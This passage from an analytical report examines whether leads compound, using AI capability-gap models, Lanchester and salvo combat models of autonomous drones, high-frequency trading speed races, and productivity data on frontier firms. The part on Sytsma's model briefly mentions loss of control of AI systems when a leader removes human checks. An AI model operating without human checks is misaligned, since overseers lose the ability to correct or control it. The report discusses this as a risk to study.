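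That leaves about 1,500 runs in which the technology gap decays. The lead closes in a little over half of them, and about 5 percent reach a hundredfold gap. If the range had stopped at zero, the reported share of hundredfold gaps would have been about 5 percent instead of 51 percent. These percentages are shares of the parameter combinations Sytsma chose to examine, not probabilities, and he does not present them as a forecast.

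The upper limit of 0.50 is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from AI software that improves by 1.4 a year in logarithms and assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. He then assumes that half of this matters for technology as a whole and that a quarter of the advantage survives diffusion, which leaves about 0.5. This is the amount by which the leader outgrows the follower each year, so it belongs in s in the gap equation. In the model, however, it is part of k, which is multiplied by the existing gap. Both give the same result when the logarithmic gap is 1, but when the gap is 4, the model's leader gains four times as much each year as the calculation supports.

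Sytsma also tested whether the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest response cut the leader's learning and reinvestment by 30 percent and made its technology and hardware gaps decay faster. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs with decaying technology, but in only 12 percent of those with self-reinforcing technology. The follower also has less time when technology is self-reinforcing. According to Sytsma's summary of the report, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years without self-reinforcing technology and 10 years with it.

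### Human labour and changing feedback

The RAND model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so doubling the amount of AI at work doubles its contribution, even if human reviewers or managers are scarce. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that feedback through deployment weakens while people still matter to production. He adds that this effect disappears as AI becomes dominant.

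That last result holds only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for AI-generated code and the human work that follows it. With that value in Sytsma's formula, a 1 percent increase in AI labour adds only 0.11 percent to effective labour once AI labour is twice human labour. If the whole loop weakened in proportion, the stable-gap parameters would fall below the first threshold even with plentiful hardware (0.009 against 0.0225), but the development flywheel would still exceed it (0.09 against 0.04).

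The model also keeps the strength of each feedback constant. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and none would widen without limit. He assumes that AI systems can be deployed reliably, without misuse or loss of control. That assumption is most likely to fail for a leader that gains its edge by removing human checks.

### When rivals share improvements

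Burtsev extends the reproduction number to a group of developers who learn from one another. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and an improvement at either one also adds 0.3 at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can, because their combined reproduction number is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

The gap between the two developers shrinks, because one developer's advantage is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in each round. The sharing that makes the whole field accelerate also narrows this gap.

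Unequal sharing can produce the opposite result. Suppose each developer has a reproduction number of 0.9, and the leader gains 0.4 from the follower's improvements while the follower gains only 0.1 from the leader's. The field's reproduction number is again 1.1, but the leader's extra gains settle at twice the follower's, so the gap grows as both accelerate. This could happen if one laboratory read everything its rivals published but published nothing itself.

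Burtsev also simulates three kinds of field. Among closed laboratories, the leader starts with a reproduction number of 1, developers share little knowledge, and the gaps between their capabilities slowly widen. In an open field, every developer starts with a reproduction number below 1, but they share a lot of knowledge. The first developer there reaches the model's upper capability threshold after 12.6 years, compared with 16.5 years among the closed laboratories, even though research effort is 20 percent lower. In a third field, with rival blocs, 20 percent more effort and slower exchange, it takes 13.4 years. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the mechanisms, not to estimate real developers' positions.

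### A cheap model against an expensive one

Burtsev's simulations put a ceiling on capability, so a leader near that ceiling has little room left to pull away. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), from the MIT FutureTech laboratory, makes a similar argument about computing budgets. It compares a model trained for $1,000 every year with one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from annual improvements of 1.4-fold in hardware and 2.8-fold in algorithms.

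The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.155, so halving it takes nearly 90 times as much computing power. With the paper's values, the avoidable loss falls as follows:

| Year | Larger budget | Cheap model's loss (start = 100) | Expensive model's loss | Difference | Ratio |
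|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $46,000 | 53 | 29 | 24 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 35 | 13 | 22 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 12 | 1.7 | 10 | 7.2 |

The difference rises and then shrinks, even though the larger budget keeps growing. Murray's article from MIT's business school, *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years. The paper's own formula gives 3.3 years with its stated values, and about nine years with an older estimate of how loss changes with computing power.

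The result depends on the cheap model getting every improvement in algorithms. If the expensive model's developer kept those improvements secret and the cheap model benefited only from hardware gains, the difference would peak at about 65 points after almost six years and would still be 58 points after ten. The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range had moved much closer to the best ones on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For models of a fixed size, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may have stayed constant or widened.

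The ratio in the last column keeps rising. Its logarithm grows by about 0.2 a year, which in the gap equation means a constant edge with no net feedback. So in the same simulation, the lead closes if a point of loss is always worth the same, but widens if customers care how many times more errors the cheap model makes.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100 percent. On a measure without a limit, the gap persists or grows unless the measure rises extremely slowly with computing power. Suppose the cheap model completes 99 percent of steps without a mistake and the expensive one 99.86 percent. Few customers would notice the difference on a single step. But the cheap model has an even chance of finishing a task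 of about 69 steps without a mistake, and the expensive one a task of about 495. An organisation that lets an agent work for long periods without supervision would care more about the length of task it can finish than would an organisation that checks every step.

A tiny difference can also be worth a lot if the best model wins the whole contract. For other uses, a cheap system is already good enough. An inexpensive phone, for example, can beat the world chess champion. Fogelson and colleagues note that spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. If most customers were satisfied with the cheap model, the expensive model's budget could stop growing, and the gap in computing power might then close as well.

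## Attrition models: speed and numbers in autonomous forces

Armies, unlike companies competing for customers, destroy each other's ability to compete. A small military advantage can therefore compound without any learning or reinvestment, because the side that loses fewer units today has more left to fight with tomorrow. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester put this idea into equations in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), and military analysts still build on them.

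### The linear and square laws

Let x and y be the numbers of units on the two sides. The coefficient a measures how effective each y unit is at destroying x units, and b measures the reverse. Lanchester's linear law is

dx/dt = −axy

dy/dt = −bxy

This law describes one-on-one duels, as in ancient battles, and fire at an area rather than at particular targets, where a denser force takes more hits. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = a/b, so the two sides' losses stay in a fixed ratio. If 105 units fight 100 equal ones to the end, each side loses 100 and five survive.

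The square law is

dx/dt = −ay

dy/dt = −bx

Here every unit can see an enemy, aim at it and switch targets once it is out of action. Dividing again gives bx dx = ay dy, and integrating shows that bx² − ay² stays constant. If the two forces are equally effective and start with 105 and 100 units, x² − y² stays at 105² − 100² = 1,025, so the larger force still has √1,025, or about 32, units when the smaller one has none.

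Better units can make up for smaller numbers, but they have to be much better. If 80 units with doubled effectiveness fight 100 ordinary ones, the smaller force wins with about 37 survivors, since 2 × 80² − 100² = 2,800 and √(2,800/2) ≈ 37. A force half the size of its enemy needs four times the effectiveness just to draw. Numbers are squared because an extra unit adds to its side's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, while greater effectiveness only adds fire.

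The square law has positive net feedback. Let G be the logarithm of x/y. With equal effectiveness,

dG/dt = a(x/y − y/x)

which is close to 2aG while the gap is small, so k = 2a. An edge in effectiveness enters through s, which equals b − a when the forces are level. Under the linear law, equally effective forces lose units at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes and G grows steadily instead of faster and faster.

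These results are averages. If each loss is a random event, a force of 100 units beats a force of 105 in about 27 percent of square-law battles, but a force of 1,000 beats a force of 1,050 in only about 3 percent. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) contrasts Lanchester's fixed outcomes with the unpredictability of real wars.

### From one battle to the next

Suppose that both sides bring 100 fresh units to every later battle, along with any survivors, so the first side's only outside advantage is its original five extra units. Under the square law, it has 32 survivors after the first battle, 86 after the second and 157 after the third. Under the linear law, it has five survivors after each battle.

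Replacements can cancel this growth. If the losing side brings 132 units to the second battle instead of 100, the two sides are level again. In continuous fighting between equally effective forces, suppose each unit destroys an average of a enemy units per day. A side that leads by D units then loses aD fewer units per day than its opponent, so the smaller side can keep the gap steady by adding aD more replacements per day than the larger side. If a is 0.01 and the smaller side is 50 units behind, it needs one extra replacement every two days. If both sides replace every loss, the more effective side needs fewer replacements, but neither side's numbers change.

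### Where autonomy enters the equations

Under Lanchester's square law, if autonomous vehicles act 10 percent faster and this makes each one 10 percent more effective, their side's fighting strength rises by 10 percent. If autonomy instead lets the same operators run 10 percent more vehicles, strength rises by 21 percent. Coordination could make the square law apply where it otherwise wouldn't, because vehicles that share information can concentrate on enemies that others have found. Cheaper vehicles would let a side replace losses faster.

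The gain from more vehicles per operator depends on whether the vehicles survive their attacks. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), by a US Army colonel, classes cheap drones with missiles, which are fired in separate salvos. A drone that destroys itself when it strikes is closer to ammunition than to a soldier, so the fighting unit is the crew. Software that lets a crew launch twice as many drones doubles its effectiveness but doesn't give the enemy more crews to find, so the gain counts only once, in effectiveness and not also in numbers.

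### Tests against battle data

Engel's *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954) tested the square law on the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, with an extra term for American reinforcements. The Americans began with 54,000 troops and added 19,000 within a week, while the Japanese had 21,500 and no reinforcements. Engel estimated that each Japanese soldier caused 0.0544 American casualties a day and each American caused 0.0106 Japanese casualties. The defenders, who had spent months preparing fortifications, were therefore about five times as effective per soldier. But the initial American force was 2.5 times as large, which is a 6.3-fold advantage under the square law.

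Engel compared the calculated and recorded American numbers by eye and judged the fit good. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the work and found an R² of 0.994 for the square law, where R² is the share of variation a model accounts for. The best-fitting linear law reached 0.903. A logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own size, reached 0.941, and many intermediate formulas exceeded 0.99.

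So many formulas fit partly because daily Japanese figures do not exist, so a formula only had to reduce the Japanese force from 21,500 to almost none by the end. The American figures were also easy to match, since the largest increases came from reinforcements, which the model takes as given. When Stymfal calculated Japanese effectiveness separately for each day, it varied widely instead of staying constant as Lanchester assumed.

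Records from both sides of a battle test Lanchester's laws more strictly. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) searched for the coefficients that best fitted daily data from these two large Second World War battles. They found that none of the three laws fitted well or was consistently better than the others. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already rejected both the linear and the square law for the Ardennes.

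Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, give the scores from the 2004 study and from a second one, by Thomas Lucas and John Dinges, that counted only the troops fighting at Kursk each day:

| Data | Square law R² | Linear law R² | Logarithmic law R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American force size | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Ardennes, weighted troops and weapons | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
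| Kursk, weighted troops and weapons | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, troops in combat | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
| Kursk, troops in combat, four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

Lucas and Dinges also tried using the average losses in each phase, without a Lanchester equation, and this scored 0.8, the same as the three laws in the last row. Knowing whether an army was attacking, defending or withdrawing explained the losses as well as any of the laws did, so the last row is weaker support for the laws than it appears.

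Pincombe and colleagues found that on days at Kursk when the Soviet force was larger relative to the German one, Soviet losses were also larger relative to German losses. This is the opposite of what the square law predicts. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected heavier losses, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern. They also found that on most days of the battle, the amount of German small-arms fire had no relation to the number of German soldiers, contrary to the assumption in Lanchester's equations that more soldiers produce more fire.

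*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) modifies the Lanchester model and reports errors below 0.5 percent for German losses early in the battle of Kursk, compared with 7 percent for another model. But this result covers only one side of a battle whose outcome was already known, so it is little help in judging whether a small lead would grow in a new war.

### Cover, space and detection

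The square law assumes that every unit has a target in view. If terrain lets only 20 of 100 units fire at once, the other 80 are reserves, and adding more units enlarges the reserve without increasing firepower. Stymfal notes that this happened even at Iwo Jima. For the first four days, part of the American force fought separately in the south, but the northern front had no room for it anyway. Cover and dispersal have a similar effect because units must find an enemy before they can concentrate fire on it.

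According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, the political scientist Stephen Biddle makes a broader criticism. He argues that how commanders use their forces, including cover and dispersal, largely determines results, yet combat modellers treat it as constant or leave it out because they think they cannot measure it. Biddle does not offer a proven replacement, and he says predictions based on the use of forces also have a poor record. The institute's founder, Trevor Dupuy, thought that adding combat power brought diminishing returns beyond a certain point, which would weaken the feedback as a lead became large.

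Recent models of autonomous swarms track each vehicle's position as well as the number of vehicles. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) simulates a swarm that attacks a valuable target while defending vehicles drive it away. If the model calculates losses separately from movement, defenders that have almost certainly been destroyed continue to repel attackers. The paper shows that this error, which it calls "ghost herding," can substantially change estimates of how many defenders a force needs.

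### The salvo model

Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, replaced Lanchester's continuous fire with separate exchanges of missiles. In each exchange, the number of ships a fleet loses is

(accurate missiles arriving − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose two fleets each have ten ships. Every ship fires four accurate missiles, can intercept three incoming ones and goes out of action after two hits. If both fleets fire at the same time, each faces 40 missiles, intercepts 30 and loses five ships to the other ten. If one fleet's ships fire five missiles each instead of four, 20 get through and the other fleet loses all ten ships, so a 25 percent increase in firepower doubles the damage.

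Speed can matter even more. Suppose two equal fleets can each fire four missiles per ship, but one fires first and leaves the other with only five ships. Those five ships fire 20 missiles in reply, but the first fleet can intercept 30, so it loses nothing. Faster detection and decisions could therefore determine who wins, much as arriving first can win a trade in high-speed financial markets. But if every ship could intercept five missiles, neither the extra firepower nor firing first would sink any ships.

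According to Davis, Hughes expected to find that navies should concentrate their power in fewer, more capable ships, but his model showed that a weaker, dispersed fleet could win by firing first. Davis thinks both Hughes's model and Lanchester's apply to drone warfare. Where cheap sensors and drones are active, large groups of troops attract attacks, so Hughes's case for dispersal applies. Once a force has suppressed them, it can concentrate to take an objective. A larger force can then use its numbers, as in Lanchester's model, but only until the enemy's drones return.

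### Production and countermeasures in Ukraine

Ukraine planned to make 5 million drones in 2025, up from 800,000 in 2023, according to Chigot and Langlois-Berthelot's *How experience in Ukraine is redefining military balances*. Russia has also expanded production enormously, as RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* reports, so the rise in Ukrainian output does not show that Ukraine's lead grew. Chigot and Langlois-Berthelot also associate heavier drone use with lower marginal returns.

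Ukraine's early lead in drones came partly from many small producers working directly with military units. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, says this made production harder to bomb and let makers adapt drones to each unit's needs. But Ukraine's drone forces ended up with more than 250 models of varying quality. Open Forum's *Brains v brutality* argues that Russia became better at mass-producing successful designs and overtook Ukraine in some areas, such as drones guided through optical fibre.

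Countermeasures also erode advantages quickly. Davis reports that each side often adapts to the other's innovations in less than twelve weeks. How much an edge can compound in that time depends on how fast the two sides lose units. Suppose that two equal forces follow the square law without replacements, and one is 10 percent more effective for twelve weeks. The more effective force ends with 26 percent more units than its enemy if losses start at about 1 percent a day, but only 0.9 percent more if they start at about 0.1 percent a day. Replacements would reduce either lead.

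There is much less evidence on autonomy itself. Re: Russia (2025) cites estimates that drones cause up to 70 percent of Russian losses of troops and equipment, but such figures count autonomous drones together with the many that people fly by remote control. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes Ukrainian drones that can recognise targets and coordinate strikes, and credits autonomy with reducing human workload and increasing combat effects. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) is more cautious, noting that swarming features cost extra and exist on only a few types of drone.

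The same paper compares cheap piloted drones with more expensive munitions in a simulated campaign. For the same result, the cheap drones cost about a tenth as much to buy but require about three times as many attacks. The inputs are illustrative estimates, and the costs leave out logistics. The paper concludes that numbers can make up for low effectiveness only where supplies arrive steadily and there are enough operators, since each pilot typically flies one drone at a time.

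Autonomy could let each pilot control more drones, but Davis expects larger drone fleets to require more people, because someone still has to load, repair and update the drones. If maintenance crews are already fully occupied, letting each pilot control twice as many drones will not double the number in action.

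## High-frequency trading: what a speed advantage has earned

In Hughes's salvo model, a fleet that fires first can win with no other advantage. Speed helps in much the same way in share trading, where the records are far better because exchanges log orders to the microsecond (a millionth of a second). High-frequency trading firms let software buy and sell without a person approving each order. Their main rivals do the same, so autonomy alone no longer gives any of them an edge, and they compete to have the fastest machines.

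### How the first message takes the trade

A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Suppose a seller in New York is offering 1,000 shares of the fund at $500.00 when the futures price jumps, so that each share is now worth $500.05. The offer is now stale, and several firms' programs send orders to buy while the seller's program tries to cancel it. The exchange's computer handles these messages one at a time. If a buyer's message comes first, that buyer gains $50 at the seller's expense and the other buyers get nothing.

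Economists call this latency arbitrage, after latency, the delay between a signal and the response to it. The winner has no information that its rivals lack. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out that some firm would collect the money even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, because the exchange must still put one message first.

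The winner earns $50 whether it arrives five microseconds ahead or five thousand, so payment depends on rank, not absolute speed. According to *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015), traders would much rather have a link that is faster than everyone else's, even if it sometimes fails. A link that works only 60 percent of the time, but always arrives first when it does, wins 60 percent of the races and leaves 40 percent to a slightly slower link that never fails.

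### Shorter openings, the same prize

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied arbitrage between Chicago futures and New York shares, in which traders profit when the two prices briefly diverge. According to the Richmond Fed's account of the paper, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but opportunities remained as profitable as before. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react would have been fast enough for the typical opportunity in 2005 but too slow in 2011. Profits didn't fall because they depend on how far the price jumps, while speed only determines which firm collects them. The paper estimated that this arbitrage was worth about $75 million a year.

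Firms competed for such prizes with microwave links between cities, undersea cables, algorithms built into computer chips, and space for their machines inside or next to exchanges. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to invest even though all would be better off if none did.

Suppose three equally fast firms share $30 million a year, and a faster link costs $4 million a year. If only one firm buys the link, it takes the whole $30 million. Once all three have it, each earns $10 million as before but pays $4 million for the link, and any firm that gives it up earns nothing. If a second upgrade adds another $4 million to each firm's yearly costs, the three spend a total of $24 million a year to divide the same $30 million.

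### Who won the races in London

Researchers had long struggled to measure these races because ordinary market data omit the losing orders, which arrive too late to change the exchange's public list of offers. Aquilina and colleagues used a British regulator's legal powers to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message records, including failed attempts, for 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The records contained about 2.2 billion messages on the 350 largest British companies.

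The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would arrive close enough together to look like a race.

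The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for an average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22 percent of its trading volume.

A tiny speed advantage was enough to win the whole prize in a single FTSE 100 race, but no firm came close to dominating the industry. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. The same six sent about 85 percent of the first losing messages, so they were mostly beating one another. The most successful firm won 21 percent of all races and was the first loser in another 18 percent, so it won only 54 percent of the races in which it came first or second. The second firm won 18 percent of races, and each firm ranked seventh to tenth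 won between 2 and 4 percent.

Aquilina and colleagues found that the average race was worth only about £2 and that the winner lost money in a fifth of races, measured against the market price a second later. They estimate that races in Britain were worth about £60 million a year in total. If each firm earned in proportion to its share of wins, the most successful one would have made about £13 million of that before costs. Extrapolating to share markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

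Other traders pay for this, because anyone who posts an offer risks losing money on it when its price goes out of date, and so asks for a better price. Races accounted for about a third of the effective spread, a standard measure of the cost of trading immediately. On trades outside the races, the cost was 0.0053% of the value traded, or £53 on a trade of £1 million. Aquilina and colleagues think households can ignore a charge of this size when they plan their savings, but large investors can't.

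### Whether the fastest stay ahead

Nine weeks of data cannot show whether a lead lasts, but *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency firms trading 25 large Swedish shares for five years, from 2010 to 2014. The study estimated each firm's reaction time from how quickly it placed a new order after another trader accepted one of its standing offers.

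The fastest firm in a given month earned about 51,000 Swedish kronor a day. The next four earned about 26,000 each, and slower firms about 11,000. Once Baron and colleagues accounted for a firm's speed rank, its absolute speed no longer had a statistically significant effect on its revenue. The fastest firms earned more because they reached more of the profitable trades before anyone else, and they did not clearly earn more per krona traded.

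In 2010, the fastest firm's reaction time was about 62 microseconds, while the top five as a group were above 1,280. By 2014, the leader was down to about 10 microseconds and the rest of the top five had almost caught up. The speed gap among these firms narrowed, as it does in the gap equation when net feedback is negative. But the industry's revenue stayed as concentrated as before, even though new firms entered. This may be because a lead of a few microseconds is still enough to be first.

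Entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) found similar results for American futures in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, an earlier version of their work. Revenue kept going disproportionately to the top performers, which they considered consistent with a winner-takes-all industry.

This is good evidence that the group at the top lasts, but weaker evidence that any one firm stays first. Baron and colleagues ranked the firms afresh each month, so "the fastest firm" could be a different company each time. Ranks also changed when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to computers housed in its own building in 2011 and 2012. Three firms rose after these upgrades and four fell. The firms that rose increased their revenue more than those that fell, which suggests that higher rank causes higher revenue.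 Baron and colleagues call this result suggestive because it is based on only seven firms.

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found separate transactions only a few microseconds apart in data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange. Its leading explanation is that traders still race each other, as they did in London. CME's public data leave out failed attempts, so they don't show who wins, loses or profits.

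### How much of the prize went on equipment

Company accounts suggest that the leading firms keep a lot of their winnings, even though the prisoner's dilemma suggests that firms spend much of them on keeping up with one another. Baron and colleagues found in the filings of five large high-frequency firms that profits were 27 to 65 percent of trading revenue. At three of the firms in 2014, fixed costs, which include communications, data and equipment, were 18 to 27 percent of revenue. One of the five, Virtu, told investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

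These accounts probably understate what the race for speed costs the industry as a whole. They come from firms that did well enough to go public or attract attention, and they leave out slower firms that bought similar equipment and then left the market. They also cover all of each firm's trading, and much of the profit may have come from skills other than winning races. Spending on speed clearly did not use up everything the winners earned, but it is uncertain how much of the total profit available from speed it used up. For firms outside the top group, the equipment may well have cost more than it earned.

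### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues blame the arms race on the rules of exchanges and propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. In the New York example, the firms that saw the futures jump would all bid in the same auction. They would push the price up towards $500.05, so most of the $50 would go to the seller.

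A tiny edge would then almost never matter. A firm five microseconds faster than its rival would gain only when an auction closed within those five microseconds, about once in 20,000 times. An edge of 7 milliseconds would still decide 7 percent of cases, so firms would have some reason to avoid being slow but little reason to compete over microseconds.

A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange delays some messages. If it delays orders that accept an offer but lets cancellations through at once, the owner of a stale offer has time to withdraw it. Delaying every message equally would not help the owner, because the messages would still arrive in the same order. The Chicago Stock Exchange, Cboe's EDGA exchange, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange proposed speed bumps between 2016 and 2019, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus among regulators about what to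 do.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that a market design without latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 percent. This figure is projected from trading under the existing rules, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of costs before and after an exchange switched designs. It also assumes that the new design would remove the whole cost of latency arbitrage and that traders who post offers would pass the saving on to investors.

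Exchanges may resist design changes that would end the speed race. According to a16z crypto's account of a talk by Eric Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would give its best customers less reason to pay. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites research warning that exchanges may design speed bumps to maximise their own profits, which would not necessarily end the race. It proposes charging for speed in real time instead, with higher prices during bursts of trading. Races would continue, but only when speed was useful, and expensive equipment would spend less time idle.

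### Other contests between machines

Traders on public blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, also compete to be the first to exploit price differences. *Do backrun auctions protect traders?* (2024) notes that these winner-takes-all races encourage heavy spending on infrastructure and fast algorithms. It also argues that blockchains are a good place to test more orderly ways of competing, because their trading rules are programmable.

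A small speed advantage should be similarly valuable wherever the first automated system to act gets the entire gain, such as when agents compete to claim a scarce item at a fixed price. An agent that answers a millisecond sooner gains almost nothing if the buyer can wait a minute and compare offers.

How long a speed advantage lasts depends on what rivals can buy. Trading firms could rent space in the same exchange and buy similar chips, so the fastest firms reached similar speeds within a few years. If a leader owned the only fast route, or if its software relied on methods that others could not discover, its lead might last much longer.

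Winning a race earns a trading firm money that can help pay for its next upgrade, but it does not directly make the firm faster, and a rival with enough capital can buy the same upgrade without having won anything. A speed lead of this kind can earn a high income for years without growing. It would compound more readily if each win also produced something that made the next one easier and that rivals could not buy, such as private data for improving the software.

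## Company data: how leading firms pulled away after digital technology spread

The speed gap between trading firms narrowed because anyone with enough money could buy the same equipment. Most companies could also buy the computers and software that spread through business in the 1990s and 2000s. Yet the most productive firms moved further ahead of the others during those years.

### The frontier and the laggards

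Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), in *The Best versus the Rest*, compared company accounts from 24 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Within each industry and year, they called the most productive 5 percent of firms the global frontier and all other firms laggards. A typical industry had about 80 frontier firms. Their simplest measure was labour productivity, which is value added (sales minus what a firm pays other firms for goods and services) per employee. The OECD's reprint of *The best versus the rest* gives these growth rates for 2001 to 2013, from which the last column follows:

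| | Frontier, yearly growth | Laggards, yearly growth | Rise in the ratio over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8% | 0.6% | 30% |
| Services | 3.6% | 0.4% | 47% |

In a revised version of the paper, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019) report that frontier manufacturers produced about 3.6 times as much per worker as laggards in 2013. At the growth rates in the table, the ratio would have been about 2.8 in 2001. The widening in manufacturing came from multi-factor productivity, the output left unexplained after counting workers and capital, and none of it came from frontier firms adding machinery faster. The gap in multi-factor productivity widened by about 2 percent a year in manufacturing, 3 percent in most services and 6 percent in data services, such as hosting and web portals.

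About three quarters of the widening in the labour productivity gap had happened by 2007. The gap then widened more slowly, whereas a constant positive k would have made it widen faster each year, but the financial crisis makes the later years hard to interpret.

### Slower catch-up

Andrews and colleagues also found that firms further behind the frontier grew faster throughout the period, as one would expect if laggards can copy what leaders already do. But this effect weakened by almost 30 percent between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, and most of the decline came before the crisis.

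In the gap equation, slower copying means a smaller d. If k is negative and comes entirely from diffusion, the lead, measured as a logarithm, settles at s/d. A 30 percent fall in d would make that logarithm 1.43 times as large, raising the ratio from 2.8 to a little over 4. The ratio for manufacturing in 2013 lies between those values. The comparison is rough because it applies an estimate for individual firms to the average of a changing group and assumes that the gap was stable in 2001. Still, a gap can widen for years without any positive feedback if imitation slows down.

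The regression probably overstates how much laggards learn. A firm that has one bad year looks far behind and then recovers, and the regression counts that recovery as catching up even if the firm copied nothing. The decline in the catch-up effect over time is therefore more informative than its size in any one year.

Productivity grew more slowly in industries where the gap between leading firms and the rest widened faster. The average rate of widening was associated with 0.6 percentage points less productivity growth a year, apparently because the laggards' stagnation outweighed the leaders' gains.

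### Whether the same firms stayed ahead

Andrews and colleagues chose the frontier firms again each year, so the gap between the two groups could widen even if no single firm kept pulling away. In services, only 33 percent of the frontier firms of 2001–2003 had been at the frontier two years earlier. By 2011–2013 the share had risen to 43 percent, so leaders were staying at the frontier longer, but more than half of the group was still new. Many of the newcomers came from just below the frontier.

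The top 5 percent of firms each year includes some that just happened to have a good year. More erratic results would therefore make the frontier seem to pull away even if no firm had a lasting advantage. Andrews and colleagues checked for this by averaging productivity over three years, and the gap still widened.

The largest firms by sales also seem to have become harder to displace. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2020), by James Bessen and colleagues, found that rivals displaced the largest American firms in their industries less often after 2000 than in the decades before. The paper links the change to the leaders' investment in intangible assets, especially software they developed themselves. The best evidence that leads last therefore tracks which firms stay on top, while the evidence that leads widen measures the gap between two groups of firms whose members change, so neither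 follows a single firm as its advantage compounds.

### Prices and missing firms

Company accounts record revenue, not output, so a firm that raises its prices can look more productive. To correct for this, Andrews and colleagues estimated each firm's mark-up, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit. They divided the elasticity of output with respect to labour by the wage share of value added. For example, if 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent and wages are 50 percent of value added, the mark-up is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. Rising mark-ups explained about a third of the widening productivity gap in services before the crisis, but little of it in manufacturing.

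*Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) argues that this method needs the elasticity of physical output. An elasticity estimated from revenue reveals little or nothing about mark-ups, so the correction may have removed too much or too little of the gap.

The sample also leaves out firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer, and its American firms are mostly listed companies. Company accounts miss much of what firms spend on training, brands and reorganisation, so some of the measured productivity lead may be a return on investment that the accounts do not show. But the gap still widened when Andrews and colleagues used narrower industries, left out members of corporate groups (which can shift profits between subsidiaries) or defined the frontier as the top 10 percent, so it is unlikely to come from any one of these choices.

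### Superstar firms

Market share is another measure of a lead. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used American census records from 1982 to 2012 to study whether sales had shifted towards the most productive firms. The four largest firms' share of industry sales rose by an average of 1 percentage point every five years in manufacturing and 2.3 points in retail, or about 6 and 14 points over the 30 years.

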